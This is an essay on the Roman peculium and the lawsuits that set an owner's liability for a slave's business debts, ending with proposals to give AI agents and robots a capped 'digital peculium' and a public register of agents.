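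The lender also had to consider whether the captain could use the money where he was. Africanus gave the example of a loan to buy a sail on an island where no sails were for sale. He applied almost the same test to loans to a shop's manager, where the lender had to know that the manager needed the goods he proposed to buy. In both cases the lender had to check what he could find out before lending, and the ship's operator or shop-owner bore the risk of what happened to the money afterwards.

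This division of risk matters most when the captain keeps the money. The jurist Ofilius considered this problem in the late Republic. If the captain borrowed money to repair the ship but later decided to keep it, Ofilius held the operator liable for having appointed such a man. He held that the operator was not liable if the captain meant to cheat the lender from the start and did not expressly say that the money was for the ship.

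A captain might also say the money is for the ship but intend from the start to steal it. Alan Watson, a historian of Roman law, thought the operator was liable even then, because the captain had expressly borrowed for the ship. Candy rejects this rule as too broad. He thinks Ofilius was discussing only a captain who at first meant to pay for repairs that the ship needed.

Candy is right that a captain's statement could not be enough by itself, since Africanus required the ship to need repairs. If the ship did need them, though, it is hard to see why the captain's secret intention should matter. The lender could inspect a broken mast but could not tell whether the captain was already planning to steal the money. Africanus mentioned only the lender's knowledge and the state of the ship, and under his test the lender would probably recover.

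Ulpian held that the operator, not the creditor, also bore the loss if a captain was dishonest about the price of things he bought. Candy thinks the captain in this case had borrowed the money to buy them. For example, he might borrow 3,500 sesterces for rope that cost 3,000 and keep the difference. Ulpian's ruling is consistent with Africanus if the lender had to notice a loan that was far too large but did not have to know the exact price of rope.

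If the operator had to pay for a captain's fraud, an owner could hardly refuse to pay because his manager had merely made a bad bargain. A manager appointed to buy oil was still acting within his appointment if he honestly paid too much for it. Julian's case of the eight aurei had a different result because the owner had approved a single purchase at a stated price, and Julian did not mention any appointment to a business.

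### When the owner gave the order

An owner who ordered a particular transaction was also liable for it in full, even if he had not appointed a manager. The creditor could bring the actio quod iussu, the claim for what a slave or child did on the order of the head of the household. Ulpian thought this right because someone who deals with a slave on the owner's order is, in a way, dealing with the owner. Gaius's point about good faith is even stronger here than in the case of a manager, since the owner had approved the deal itself.

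The owner could give the order in front of a witness, by letter, by word of mouth or through a messenger. He could authorize a single contract or invite the other party to do any business with the slave at the owner's risk. He could withdraw the order before the slave made the contract, provided he told the other party. Signing the slave's written contract counted as an order, and so did approving the deal afterwards. An owner who guaranteed his slave's debt was liable only on the guarantee, and if the guarantee was invalid, the creditor could not treat it as an order instead.

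As with an appointment, the owner was liable only for what he had authorized. If he told someone to lend his slave money at six per cent interest, he owed the amount he had authorized. If the slave also pledged the owner's land as security without permission, the pledge had no effect. If two people owned the slave and only one gave the order, the creditor could bring this lawsuit only against that owner.

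The owner's full liability under all three lawsuits therefore depended on what he had authorized, or on what his appointment and notices had led others to think he had authorized. The size of the peculium did not affect whether he was fully liable. An owner who gave his slave 100,000 sesterces but no appointment or order was liable only up to the value of the peculium, though that might have been enough to pay a seller owed 14,000.

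Creditors did not always record which kind of claim they would have. *Financial Transactions by Women in Puteoli* (Jakab 2013) examines wax tablets from the archive of the Sulpicii, a family of moneylenders in a port near Naples. On one tablet, a slave called Pyramus promises to repay 4,000 sesterces. The damaged text also mentions 20,000 sesterces and the account of his owner, Caesia Priscilla. The tablets' editor, Giuseppe Camodeca, connected her account only with the 20,000. On that reading, Pyramus could have borrowed the 4,000 for himself. Jakab thinks the lender charged the new 4,000 loan to Priscilla too, and that Pyramus only collected the cash.

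If Priscilla had ordered the loan, she owed the full 4,000. If Pyramus had borrowed for himself, the lender could normally collect only up to the value of his peculium. Another tablet, from March 52, records a loan of 1,000 sesterces to Niceros, a slave who worked as a cashier for the town of Puteoli. He gave his job title and promised to repay the loan on 1 July, but did not say whether he was borrowing for the town. Jakab thinks he probably borrowed on his own peculium, although he may have been acting for the town.

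## When the owner profits or knows: two corrections to limited liability

Suppose Pyramus borrowed his 4,000 sesterces without an order from Caesia Priscilla and used the money to pay one of her creditors. She would be 4,000 sesterces better off, but under the actio de peculio the lender could recover only what Pyramus's peculium held after she deducted her own claims. The praetor therefore allowed the actio de in rem verso, a claim against the owner for whatever the slave had used in the owner's affairs. He also allowed the actio tributoria against an owner who knew his slave was trading with the peculium. Such an owner had to share the trading stock with the other creditors and could not pay himself first.

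### What the slave spent on the owner

Ulpian's general test, in Scott's translation, was whether a free agent who had spent the same money, with or without instructions, could have claimed it back from his principal. Gaius gave the examples of paying the owner's creditors, repairing a house that was falling down and buying grain for the owner's slaves. If a slave borrowed 10,000 sesterces and paid 5,000 of it to his owner's creditor, the owner owed that 5,000 whatever the peculium was worth, and the rest only up to the value of the peculium. The lender could claim both parts in one lawsuit. The judge looked first at what the slave had spent on the owner, and valued the peculium only if that did not cover the debt.

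The owner could be liable for what the slave spent on his behalf even if he did not end up richer. Grain for his household counted once the slave had put it in the granary, even if it then burned, and so did the cost of propping up a building that fell down anyway. The owner would have suffered the same losses if he had bought the grain or the props himself. But if the slave borrowed money and decorated the house with stucco, the owner owed nothing unless he had ordered or agreed to the work. Ulpian thought the owner should not have to pay for something he would not have done himself, though he had to let the lender remove the decoration if this would not damage the house.

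The same reasoning helps to explain the rule on prices. Ulpian, following Pomponius, held that an owner owed the full price of things he needed but only the value of things he did not. Suppose a slave agrees to pay 1,200 sesterces for grain worth 1,000. If the household needs the grain, the owner owes 1,200, because he would have had to buy grain somewhere and an agent could have charged him what it cost. If the slave buys a field on the same terms, the owner owes only 1,000, since he might never have wanted a field and has gained no more than its value. The seller has to claim the other 200 from the peculium. If the field is worth more than its price, the owner owes only the price. The jurists did not separate necessary purchases from others very firmly, since Gaius's textbook lists an estate among the necessary ones.

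A lender had to watch what the slave did with the money. If the slave borrowed it for the owner's business and then kept it, the owner owed nothing under this lawsuit, even if the slave had always been honest before. Lenders to a ship's captain did not run this risk, because they could rely on the operator having appointed him. But Africanus made the owner liable if the slave borrowed for the owner's business and lost the money without negligence. The owner therefore had to repay the lender if robbers took the coins on the way to the grain market, but not if the slave gambled them away.

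Two creditors could also have claims against the owner for the same purchase. A slave might borrow money for clothes, lose the money, then buy the clothes on credit and give them to the owner's other slaves. Ulpian thought the owner was liable to both the lender and the seller. Gaius thought it unjust for the owner to pay twice and preferred the more diligent claimant, presumably the one who acted first.

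This lawsuit had no time limit. Labeo, a jurist of Augustus's time, explained why creditors needed it even though they already had the actio de peculio. An owner might honestly take the peculium away, or the slave might die and the year for suing on the peculium might run out. In either case the owner would still have benefited from what the slave had spent on him.

### Thirty owed and forty borrowed

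The owner could subtract what the slave owed him from what the slave had spent on him. In Ulpian's example, a slave who owes his owner thirty aurei borrows forty from someone else and spends it on the owner's slaves or on paying "his creditor". "His creditor" must mean the owner's creditor, because Paulus held that a slave who paid his own creditor had spent nothing on the owner. The lender can recover ten aurei under the actio de in rem verso. If the slave had owed his owner forty, the lender could have recovered nothing.

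The lender may still recover the other thirty. By spending forty on his owner, the slave has in effect repaid his debt of thirty, so the owner presumably cannot deduct that debt again when the judge values the peculium. If the slave has goods worth thirty, the lender can collect the thirty from them. If he has nothing, the lender gets only ten, and the owner keeps thirty aurei of the lender's money as repayment of a debt that the slave could not otherwise have paid.

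A later debt had the same effect. If the slave spent ten aurei on his owner and then borrowed ten from the owner, the lender lost this claim against the owner. The claim did not revive if the owner later owed the slave the same sum. It also ended if the owner reimbursed the slave. If the owner did so to harm the lender, knowing that the slave would probably lose the money, the lender could instead bring a separate action for bad faith. A lender had no easy way to learn of any of these dealings.

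Alfenus, a jurist of the late Republic, discussed a slave who farmed land leased from his owner. The oxen the owner had given him turned out to be unsuitable, so the owner told him to sell them and buy others with the proceeds. The slave sold the oxen and bought new ones, but he did not pay for them and later became insolvent. The seller sued the owner, who now had the new oxen.

Alfenus allowed the seller only the amount by which the new oxen were worth more than the old ones had fetched. If the slave had sold the old pair for ten aurei and the new pair was worth twelve, the seller could recover two. The owner had already provided ten aurei for the purchase, and the slave had spent them on something else. The seller could recover the rest of his price only from the peculium, after the owner's deduction. This was hard on the seller, because the owner had the oxen. If the slave had been a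 manager appointed to buy oxen, the owner would have borne the loss of the ten aurei.

Because of this lawsuit, an owner could owe more than the peculium was worth. *Agency Problems and Organizational Costs in Slave-Run Businesses* (Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci, 2020) reports M. Montanari's objection that the owner's liability was therefore technically not limited. *Incomplete Organizations* (Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire, 2014) describes the limit as the value of the peculium plus any distributions or benefits the owner had received from it.

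Montanari is right that an owner could lose more than the peculium, but the extra liability covered only what the slave had spent on the owner's own affairs, so "distributions" is too broad a term for it. Ulpian held that an owner who took the peculium away, or to whom the slave gave things from it, could not be sued on this ground for what he received. Tryphoninus pointed out that otherwise an owner would be liable as soon as his slave had any peculium, since the slave's property already made the owner richer. Creditors could challenge a withdrawal only by showing bad faith.

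### An owner who knew of the trade

An owner who knew of the trade and did not object lost his usual priority over the trading stock. According to Ulpian, tolerating the trade was enough, even if the owner did not want it.

Paulus explained how an owner's liability for a slave who ran a ship depended on the owner's involvement. If the owner consented, he was liable in full. If he knew but had not consented, creditors could use the actio tributoria, and if he did not know, they had only the actio de peculio. An owner who tolerated a business had not invited anyone to rely on him, so there was little reason to make him pay all its debts. But he had let others supply a business he could have stopped, so it would have been unfair for him to pay himself first out of their goods.

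This gave owners a reason not to find out what their slaves were doing. Ulpian and Pomponius partly dealt with this by treating an agent's knowledge as the owner's, so an owner could not keep his priority by leaving everything to a steward. He could still keep it by objecting to the trade. Ulpian did not say that the owner had to tell the creditors, who might go on delivering goods without knowing he had objected.

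The edict covered trade in *merx*, or merchandise, a word that did not naturally include the work of clothes cleaners, tailors or weavers. The jurist Pedius nevertheless applied the edict to every kind of business. In *D.14.4.1.1 e il concetto di merx peculiaris*, Mazzoleni (2016) concludes that the jurists gradually widened the edict's protection, possibly to all commercial activity.

The creditors shared the stock, the money from sales and whatever customers still owed. Labeo added the shop's tools, which the slave had usually bought out of the business. Slaves bought with the profits and put to work in the business counted too. Silver or gold that the slave owned separately counted only if he had bought it with money from the trade. The owner could also claim a share for anything the slave owed him, even if the debt had nothing to do with the shop.

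### Thirty aurei among three creditors

*La “merx peculiaris” como patrimonio especial* describes the distribution as following the trading fund's insolvency. The owner carried it out himself. Scholars still disagree on whether a magistrate had to order it or a demand from creditors was enough, though Gaius wrote that the praetor ordered it. Creditors could bring the actio tributoria only if the owner had distributed the fund fraudulently (Cassarino 2016).

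Julian gave the example of a slave whose stock is worth thirty aurei. The owner and two other creditors have each lent the slave fifteen. The owner takes his fifteen first, which leaves fifteen for the other two. The debts total forty-five, so the stock covers two-thirds of them and each creditor should have received ten. The actio tributoria makes the owner pay the other creditors the extra five he took.

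The slave still owes his owner five aurei, since the owner lent fifteen and has kept only ten. Julian allowed the owner to deduct these five from any other property in the peculium if someone sued him on the peculium. The owner lost his priority over the stock because he knew of the trade, but he kept it over the rest of the peculium.

An owner who paid out too little because he did not know how much the slave had invested in the business was not liable, but he committed fraud if he learned the facts and still did not pay the proper shares. Labeo also allowed the lawsuit against an owner who denied that the slave owed a creditor anything, since otherwise owners could have profited by denying every debt. An owner who deliberately sold the stock too cheaply or let it go to ruin was liable too. If he did not want the trouble of dividing the stock, he could hand it over, and the praetor would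 appoint an arbiter to divide it.

Creditors did not have to race each other to judgment, whereas under the actio de peculio they did. If only one came forward, he received his full debt, or as much of it as the stock could cover, but he had to give security that he would repay part if others appeared later. A creditor who held some of the stock as a pledge had priority over the owner.

### Shops on both sides of the Tiber

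If a slave had two shops in the same trade, one in the Bucinum and one across the Tiber, Ulpian thought it fairest to divide the stock of each among that shop's own creditors. Otherwise the creditors of one shop would recover their losses from the other shop's goods. He applied the same rule to a slave who both made cloaks and wove linen, because each creditor had given credit to the business rather than to the slave.

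Suppose one shop has stock worth 20 aurei and owes its suppliers 20, while the other has stock worth 4 and also owes 20. If the owner has no claims of his own, the suppliers of the sound shop receive 20 and the other shop's suppliers receive 4. If all the creditors shared all the stock, each group would receive 12, and the suppliers of the sound shop would lose 8 because of a business they might never have seen.

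Hansmann and colleagues take this as evidence that the Romans understood the cost of making creditors bear risks they could not easily monitor. Medieval Italian law had a similar rule, which gave creditors who had dealt with a merchant at one location first claim to his assets there.

This protection was probably incomplete, because a supplier of the failing shop could choose the actio de peculio instead, which covered the whole fund, including the other shop's stock. Within a single shop, all the creditors shared everything, even goods bought with one creditor's money. A supplier could avoid sharing his own unsold goods by taking them as a pledge or, if he had neither been paid nor agreed to give credit, by reclaiming them as still his property.

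### One unpaid order under all six lawsuits

The enslaved oil buyer in the earlier example owes a seller 14,000 sesterces. Suppose his peculium consists of shop stock worth 15,000 and a field worth 3,000, and he also owes 6,000 to his owner and 10,000 to another merchant who supplied the shop. The table shows what the seller could recover by proving the sale and the facts in the second column.

| Lawsuit | What the seller must prove | What he can reach | Where the owner ranks | Seller receives |
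|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Actio quod iussu | The owner ordered the purchase | All the owner's property | His claim on the slave does not matter | 14,000 |
| Actio institoria | The owner put the slave in charge of a business that included buying oil | All the owner's property | His claim does not matter | 14,000 |
| Actio exercitoria | The slave was captain of the owner's ship and bought the oil for the voyage | All the owner's property | His claim does not matter | 14,000 |
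| Actio tributoria | The owner knew of the trade, did not object, and fraudulently paid out too little | The shop's stock | Equal with the other creditors | 7,000 in all |
| Actio de in rem verso | The oil went to the owner's household, which needed it | What the slave spent on the owner | He first subtracts the slave's debt | 8,000 |
| Actio de peculio | The slave had a peculium at judgment | The stock and the field | First | 12,000 or 2,000 |

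The two figures in the last row depend on who wins judgment first. After the owner's deduction, the fund is worth 12,000. The seller gets all of it if he wins first, but only 2,000 if the other merchant wins first and takes his 10,000. In the row for the actio de in rem verso, the seller could also claim his remaining 6,000 from the peculium in the same suit. The fund would be large enough to pay him even if the other merchant had already collected, provided the owner could not deduct the 6,000 a second time.

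If the oil went to the shop and the owner had neither ordered the purchase nor appointed the slave, the seller had to choose between a share of the stock and a claim on the whole peculium, and could not try both for the same debt. Gaius thought the claim on the peculium was usually better, because a slave might have only a third or a quarter of his property in the business. Here most of it is in the shop, and the claim on the peculium would bring the seller more on average than the 7,000 he would get by sharing only if he had a better than even chance of reaching judgment first.

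The six lawsuits were not meant for wrongs such as theft. If the slave had stolen the oil, the victim could bring a noxal action, and the owner could either pay the damages or hand over the slave. Gaius thought it unjust for a slave's wrongdoing to cost the owner more than the loss of the slave.

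## Whether the peculium worked as a limited company

An owner who gave a slave a peculium and otherwise kept out of the business could usually lose little more than the fund. A shareholder in a limited company is in a similar position, and scholars have often compared the two. Novkirishka-Stoyanova (2020), in *Le pécule romain et l'origine de la responsabilite limitée en droit romain*, looks to the peculium for the origin of limited liability in Roman law. Abatino, Dari-Mattiacci and Perotti (2009), in *Early elements of the corporate form*, argue that a business run by a slave had all the distinctive features of a modern corporation: it could continue when its owners changed, its manager could bind the owners, the owners had limited liability, and their personal creditors could not freely take its assets. The claim about personal creditors is the most doubtful.

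### Protecting the owner and protecting the business

Suppose a Roman puts 10,000 sesterces into an oil business and has another 50,000 in land and houses. The business does badly. It still has assets of 10,000, but it owes its suppliers 16,000.

Owner shielding protects the owner's other property from the creditors of the business. Limited liability is its complete form. Under limited liability, the suppliers collect only 10,000 of the 16,000 they are owed. Without it, the owner has to pay the remaining 6,000 from his land and houses.

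Entity shielding protects a business's assets from the owner's personal creditors. Suppose the oil business has assets of 10,000 and owes its suppliers 10,000, but its owner has borrowed 30,000 to run for public office and has no other assets. With entity shielding, the suppliers collect their 10,000 first and the campaign lenders get nothing. Without it, the suppliers and the lenders both have claims on the 10,000. If they share it in proportion to what they are owed, the suppliers receive only 2,500, although the business could have paid them in full.

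A modern company's assets are better protected from its owners' creditors than the peculium was from the master's. If a shareholder goes bankrupt, his creditors can take his shares, but they cannot make the company sell its machines to pay his debts.

Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire (2006), in *Law and the Rise of the Firm*, consider entity shielding more important than limited liability. They write that firms have prospered without limited liability, but that significant modern enterprises without entity shielding are largely unknown. One reason entity shielding matters is that it lets creditors concentrate on what they understand. In their example, a wool supplier in medieval Florence can judge the local cloth firm he sells to, but not the bank in Rome or the trading house in Bruges that one of its partners also owns.

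Another reason is that owners can arrange limited liability themselves by writing it into each contract with a supplier. But to give suppliers priority, an owner would need every present and future personal creditor to agree to be paid after them. Suppliers could hardly check that each of his personal loans included this term, so the law has to provide the priority.

### Who could claim the fund

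The peculium gave the owner's other property a good deal of protection from the business's creditors, but it probably gave the business's assets no protection from the owner's personal creditors. Hansmann and colleagues think these personal creditors could claim the peculium on equal terms with the slave's suppliers. The suppliers of the sound oil business would then have had to share its assets with the campaign lenders, while the suppliers of the failing one could not have claimed the owner's land. They call this combination "a sort of anti-entity" and know of no modern form of business organization like it.

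No surviving text clearly states whether creditors of an ordinary peculium were paid before the owner's other creditors. Hansmann and colleagues infer that they were not, because creditors of one special fund did come before the father's creditors. This was the *peculium castrense*, introduced under Augustus for what a son acquired on military service. The inference is not conclusive, since the father's creditors may have had to wait because the son could dispose of this fund himself and even leave it by will. Still, the ordinary peculium belonged to the owner, so his creditors could presumably take it like his other property unless some lost rule stopped them.

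The Italian scholars Siro Solazzi and Andrea Di Porto thought that suppliers did have priority in an ordinary peculium. Hansmann and colleagues reply that both seem to have held this view because they considered it the logical result. Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci, two of the three scholars who compared the slave's business to a corporation, elsewhere credit it with only "a small measure of entity shielding".

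Separate funds gave creditors some protection of this kind. If one of an owner's slaves sold oil and another sold cloth, each from a separate peculium, the cloth suppliers could not reach the oil fund, because their claim was limited to the value of the cloth fund. The oil suppliers were therefore protected if the cloth business failed, but not from the owner's political debts or the debts of a manager for whom he was liable in full.

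Hansmann and colleagues suggest that the Romans had good reason not to give suppliers priority. Otherwise, an owner close to ruin could have moved his property into peculia and told his slaves to borrow against it for risky ventures. He would have kept any profits, while his personal creditors bore the losses. Suppliers also needed priority less when they had only one owner's finances to investigate, though this argument is weaker if the slave had several owners.

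### Several owners and one slave

Romans who wanted to do business together could form a partnership, the *societas*, but this was awkward because one partner generally could not bind the others. Each had to join in a contract to be liable on it. In *Impresa collettiva e schiavo "manager" in Roma antica* (1984), Di Porto argued that between the second century BC and the second century AD investors had a better option, which was to own a slave together and let him trade with a peculium.

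Suppose three investors contribute to such a fund. The slave can buy and sell without all three joining every contract, and none of them risks more than the fund. He can also acquire slaves of his own and put them in charge of branches. Ulpian let the main slave's creditors reach a branch's fund, but the creditors of a branch could not reach the rest of the main fund. A failed branch therefore cost the investors roughly what they had put into it. In Di Porto's view, this amounted to a collective enterprise with limited liability.

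Roman law allowed people to invest together through the peculium of a slave they jointly owned. About a dozen passages in the Digest concern slaves with several owners and a peculium. But these passages do not show that the owners had come together to invest, because the same legal questions would have arisen if two brothers had inherited their father's enslaved shopkeeper.

Legal scholar Andreas Fleckner objects that no surviving source shows anyone using a peculium to organize a larger venture. He also considers the rules ill-suited to that purpose in some respects, according to the abstract in Legal History Blog's *Fleckner on the Peculium* (2013). Fleckner's *Roman Business Associations* explains that investors found it hard to commit capital for long because partners could withdraw their money at any time and their private creditors could seize the common assets. He thinks the peculium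 of a shared slave was even less stable, since it could be ended by anything that could end a partnership and by other events, such as the slave's death. Investors who wanted to build kilns and recover the cost over ten years could not have relied on such a peculium.

Fleckner asks whether the peculium was instead mainly a way of making gifts to slaves and children. This fits the slave who saved his tips, but it fits less well with the rules on trading stock and on creditors of separate shops. The jurists would hardly have needed those rules if slaves had only kept savings. But the rules could still have served small shops with a single owner, so they are not enough to support Di Porto's thesis.

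Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci report several other objections. Jean Andreau, a historian of Roman banking, criticized Di Porto's method and his use of the word "manager". He also pointed out that a peculium did not become the capital of a partnership just because it was separate from the owners' other property. The legal historian Alfons Bürge argued that shared slaves were often workers, not managers, and that any owner could break up the business by suing to divide the common property. Theo Mayer-Maly thought it was hard to tell how widespread the practice was. Alberto Burdese, however, sided with Di Porto.

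Bürge's most damaging point, if he is right, is that most shared slaves were workers who pressed olives or carried sacks, because that would leave few collective enterprises for Di Porto's theory to explain. Di Porto could give up the word "manager" and still keep his account of who paid the creditors.

### Why the businesses stayed small

Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci accept that most businesses run by slaves were small or medium-sized, but they argue this shows that the arrangement had a natural limit, not that it was unimportant. In their account, the people involved knew different things and could act without the others seeing, and the cost of checking on one another rose faster than the size of the business.

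If every owner has to watch every other, two owners need two sets of checks, three need six and ten need ninety. In general, *n* owners need *n*(*n* − 1). At some point another investor's money is no longer worth the extra checking. But ten owners might instead have chosen one of their number to inspect the books. The calculation is a reason to expect a limit on the number of owners, but it doesn't show where that limit was.

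The owners had reason to watch each other. Suppose a creditor recovers 9,000 sesterces from one of three equal owners. That owner can claim 3,000 from each of the others, but if one of them is insolvent, she may have to bear his share. The rule that let the creditor sue one owner instead of all three created this risk, though the size of the fund limited it.

The jurists dealt better with owners who were not equally involved. If only one owner knew that the slave was trading, Ulpian allowed the actio tributoria against that owner alone. The other owner could still deduct everything the slave owed to either of them. If each owner had given the slave a separate peculium, a creditor could not sue one owner on the other's fund.

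The law mostly limited the losses a slave could cause his owners. When a slave exceeded his instructions, as in Julian's case of the eight aurei, the extra debt fell on the peculium. But the law could not make him competent or let his owners see what he was doing in another town. Roman accounts listed debts and credits without double-entry bookkeeping, and there is no sign that independent auditors certified them. Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci think the jurists wrote little about conflicts between owners and slaves partly because owners could use force.

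The rules against dishonest withdrawals protected the creditors, as did the separate distributions for each shop when the owner knew of the trade. But no creditor could stop the slave from borrowing more from someone else. Aubert (2009), in *Productive Investments in Agriculture*, thinks that valuing the fund would have required an independent audit of both the owner's and the slave's accounts, and for a farm, a full inventory of its equipment. Bürge noted that the owner had an interest in making the fund look small and the slave's debts to him look large, while the creditors wanted the fund to look large.

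A lender could respond by charging more interest or demanding a pledge. Either response restricted how much the slave could borrow, because a small shop could afford only so much interest and had limited assets to pledge.

All this is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that few Roman businesses needed outside investors. Hansmann and colleagues note that one prosperous family could apparently finance a typical business. Small workshops made most lamps, lead pipes and clothing, and the larger potteries and glassworks seem to have gained more from dividing up the labour than from expensive equipment. If so, the small size of Roman businesses is weak evidence of faults in the peculium. Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci have no figures for the cost of checking and leave the best size for such a business to be settled by further evidence.

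### What the slave stood to gain

Everything the slave earned belonged to his owner, so the slave needed some other reason to trade well. Some owners promised to free a slave once he had increased the fund by a stated amount. Others let him buy his freedom with part or all of the fund, or took regular payments from him. Legally, a slave who paid from the peculium gave the owner money the owner already owned, but in practice he gave up savings he had been able to use, and the owner received enough to buy another slave.

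Owners could also make the fund more valuable to the slave without freeing him. Pliny the Younger wrote that he let his slaves make informal wills, provided they left their possessions to others in the household.

A promise of freedom gave the slave a reason to increase the fund, but not always a reason to be careful. Suppose he will be freed when the fund reaches 10,000 sesterces, and it now holds 8,000. A safe deal would add 500. A risky cargo bought on credit would add 2,000 and free him this year if the ship arrived. If it sank, the fund would be ruined, but his suppliers would bear much of the loss. But he might have spent ten years saving the 8,000 and be unwilling to risk it. The promise could make him either bolder or more cautious than his creditors would have liked.

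A slave who hoped to buy his freedom also had to trust his owner not to take the peculium away first. His creditors were in less danger when he bought his freedom, because they still had the usual year to sue the owner, who now held the money.

### What survives of actual practice

Few documents show slaves using their peculia in business. It is unclear whether Pyramus and Niceros borrowed on their peculia at Puteoli, and neither loan shows several investors sharing a slave. Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci also take literary references, including some in the comedies of Plautus, to suggest that the funds were modest.

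Aubert gives some reason to think that more money was involved. He argues that upper-class Romans of the late Republic invested in production more eagerly than they liked to admit, partly by equipping farms and partly by giving funds to the slaves who ran them. But he relies largely on legal texts, including Alfenus's case of the unpaid oxen, which concerns a single owner. The land a slave leased from his owner, and the equipment that came with it, did not usually belong to the peculium, so an owner could invest heavily in a farm while exposing only a small part of that investment to the slave's creditors.

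Romans did pool capital to collect taxes and build public works for the state, using a special partnership called the *societas publicanorum*. It could survive a member's death and probably had tradable shares. Hansmann and colleagues wrote in 2006 that the largest of these partnerships had "multitudes" of limited partners, presumably hundreds. By 2014 they were more cautious. Fleckner had found no document that named more than 19 full members, and those 19 might have belonged to three different firms. Even so, this is better evidence of collective investment than anything that survives for the peculium.

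We know much more about the rules of the peculium than about how it was used. Jurists argued about the rules for nearly three centuries, from Servius to Ulpian, and a few of the disputes, such as that of Callistus, involved real people. The jurists worked out what should happen when the owner lends to the fund, empties it or sells the slave, and anyone designing a similar fund can draw on their answers. The evidence doesn't show whether the cap led owners to invest more or suppliers to charge more for credit. Historians would need to compare the terms on which slaves borrowed with and without their owners' full liability, and the surviving loans are too few and too ambiguous for that.

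## Proposals to give AI agents a peculium, and the objections

### A register of agents and their funds

A Roman seller could rarely find out what a slave's fund was worth or who else had claims on it. Katz proposed to solve this problem for software agents with a register that traders could consult. Each registered agent would have an identity that others could authenticate. Its entry would show its owner, the size of its fund, and its contingent liabilities, meaning debts that might still arise from deals it had already made. A financial institution such as an insurer would back the fund.

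Registration would be voluntary. An owner who registered an agent and provided the fund would be liable only up to the fund's value, except where there was fraud or where dangerous goods killed or injured someone. An owner who did not register the agent would probably be strictly liable (liable without proof of fault) for whatever it did.

For each deal, the two sides would agree on the most it could cost the fund, and the register would record that amount against the fund. If the shop's purchasing agent had a fund of 10,000 dollars and made a deal that could cost 4,000, the next seller would see that only 6,000 was free. A wholesaler asked to supply 14,000 dollars of goods on credit would see at once that the fund could not cover the order, whereas a Roman seller might have learned this only at judgment.

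The register would release the 4,000 dollars when the time limit for claims passed or when both sides reported being satisfied, much as traders rate each other on eBay. Katz thought contingent liabilities were the hardest part of the scheme, and they could tie up even an honest trader's fund. If the agent ordered 500 dollars of stock a week on credit and no seller bothered to confirm payment, a 10,000-dollar fund would be fully committed after twenty weeks.

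The scheme combined a deposit behind each agent, as the legal theorist Giovanni Sartor had suggested, with insurance, as the lawyer Curtis Karnow had suggested. Katz expected the financial institution to demand a deposit covering the whole fund at first. Once it knew how risky the agent was, it could accept an annual fee in place of part of the deposit. The owner of a reliable agent could then offer sellers a $10,000 fund without depositing the full amount.

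### A taxi that pays for its own repairs

Ugo Pagallo, a legal scholar at the University of Turin, proposed a "digital peculium" in a 2013 book. He wanted to protect the owners of trading robots from ruin while assuring the other party of payment. In a 2018 article, *Vital, Sophia, and Co*, he mentions registers and insurance as other ways to make such machines accountable in business.

Pagallo did not define the digital peculium directly, but Takashi Izumo, a law professor in Japan, did in 2018. Izumo adapted the historian Alan Watson's definition of the Roman peculium to describe a fund that an owner lets a robot use as if it were the robot's own, although it still belongs to the owner. In *Digital Specific Property of Robots*, Izumo called it a "chrysalis" institution, useful for supervising robots until they become fully autonomous.

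Izumo (2019), in *A Study on Digital Specific Property (Digital Peculium)*, worked out the details using a driverless taxi that takes itself to a garage. The taxi can still drive, but it has a dented bumper that would cost 1,000 dollars to repair. The owner may have agreed in advance that the garage can make cheap repairs without asking him. But whether 1,000 dollars is cheap depends on his finances and how long he means to keep the taxi, so the garage has to call him and the process is no longer automatic.

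A fund would let the garage know whether it must ask the owner before repairing the taxi. If the fund holds 500 dollars, the garage must ask, but if it holds 10,000, the garage can go ahead, and the owner cannot refuse to pay by claiming that the repair was unnecessary. An owner who plans to scrap the taxi after its next breakdown can withdraw the fund beforehand, so that the garage will call him before repairing anything.

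Izumo changed several Roman rules. The fund would be valued when the parties were ready to make payment rather than at judgment, because automated trade cannot wait for a court and a computer can report a balance immediately. The owner could not lend money to the robot, so he would have no debt to deduct before other creditors were paid. Each robot would normally have its own fund, because if ten robots shared 10,000 dollars, one might spend it all.

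The fund would also have to be kept separate from the owner's other assets, and outsiders would have to be able to see what is in it. Suppose an owner has a hundred cases of beer in each of two warehouses, one east and one west, and assigns only the eastern beer to a delivery robot. He has separated the fund, but a buyer cannot tell which beer belongs to it.

The cap would have exceptions. If the garage repaired the taxi's failed engine knowing that the fund was too small, an owner who put the taxi back to work would owe the rest of the bill, because he could not have used the taxi without the repair. This resembles the Roman claim for what a slave had spent on his owner's needs. An owner would also be liable for money he deliberately withdrew after the garage checked the fund but before it was paid. If he ignored a security flaw that let someone else drain the fund, he could not rely on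 the cap.

The garage loses its claim to the amount above the fund only if it knew, or could have known, that the fund was too small. In this respect the digital peculium resembles the notice outside a Roman shop more than the Roman peculium, which limited a seller's claim whether or not he could find out how much it held.

Izumo would allow such funds only for physical units with clear boundaries, such as taxis, refrigerators and automated warehouses. The shop's purchasing agent has no body, so it would not qualify. Katz had software in mind, and his scheme would have to rely on the authenticated identity to separate one agent from another.

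### One rule among several

Heine and Quintavalla (2023), in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, point out that the peculium was only part of the Roman solution. They argue that the law on AI should also offer several rules for different circumstances, as Roman law did by giving creditors six kinds of lawsuit. The owner of an AI system would be liable for what it did within its assigned tasks, as a Roman owner was for an appointed manager. A fund capped in advance would suit more entrepreneurial systems, which may make unforeseen contracts.

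Some proposals adapt other Roman lawsuits to cases where it is hard to say who acted. When a person and an AI system work so closely together that nobody can tell which of them broke a contract, the system's owner would be liable if she had benefited from their work. This rule is based on the actio de in rem verso. If several systems learned to fix prices together, their owners would pay into a pool for the victims, in shares set by a court, under a rule based on the actio tributoria.

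The price-fixing example extends the Roman rule far beyond its original use. Under that rule, creditors who had chosen to supply a slave's business shared stock that already existed. The victims of a cartel gave no credit, and the Roman rule doesn't help determine how much each owner should put into the pool.

The rule on appointed managers is easier to transfer, but Heine and Quintavalla apply it differently from the Romans. They suggest that an owner would not be liable for acts outside the system's tasks, although the producer or programmer might be. In such a case, a Roman seller could still sue on the peculium. If a shop's agent was meant to buy stock but ordered a racehorse, a fund could pay part of the breeder's claim without making the shop liable for the full price.

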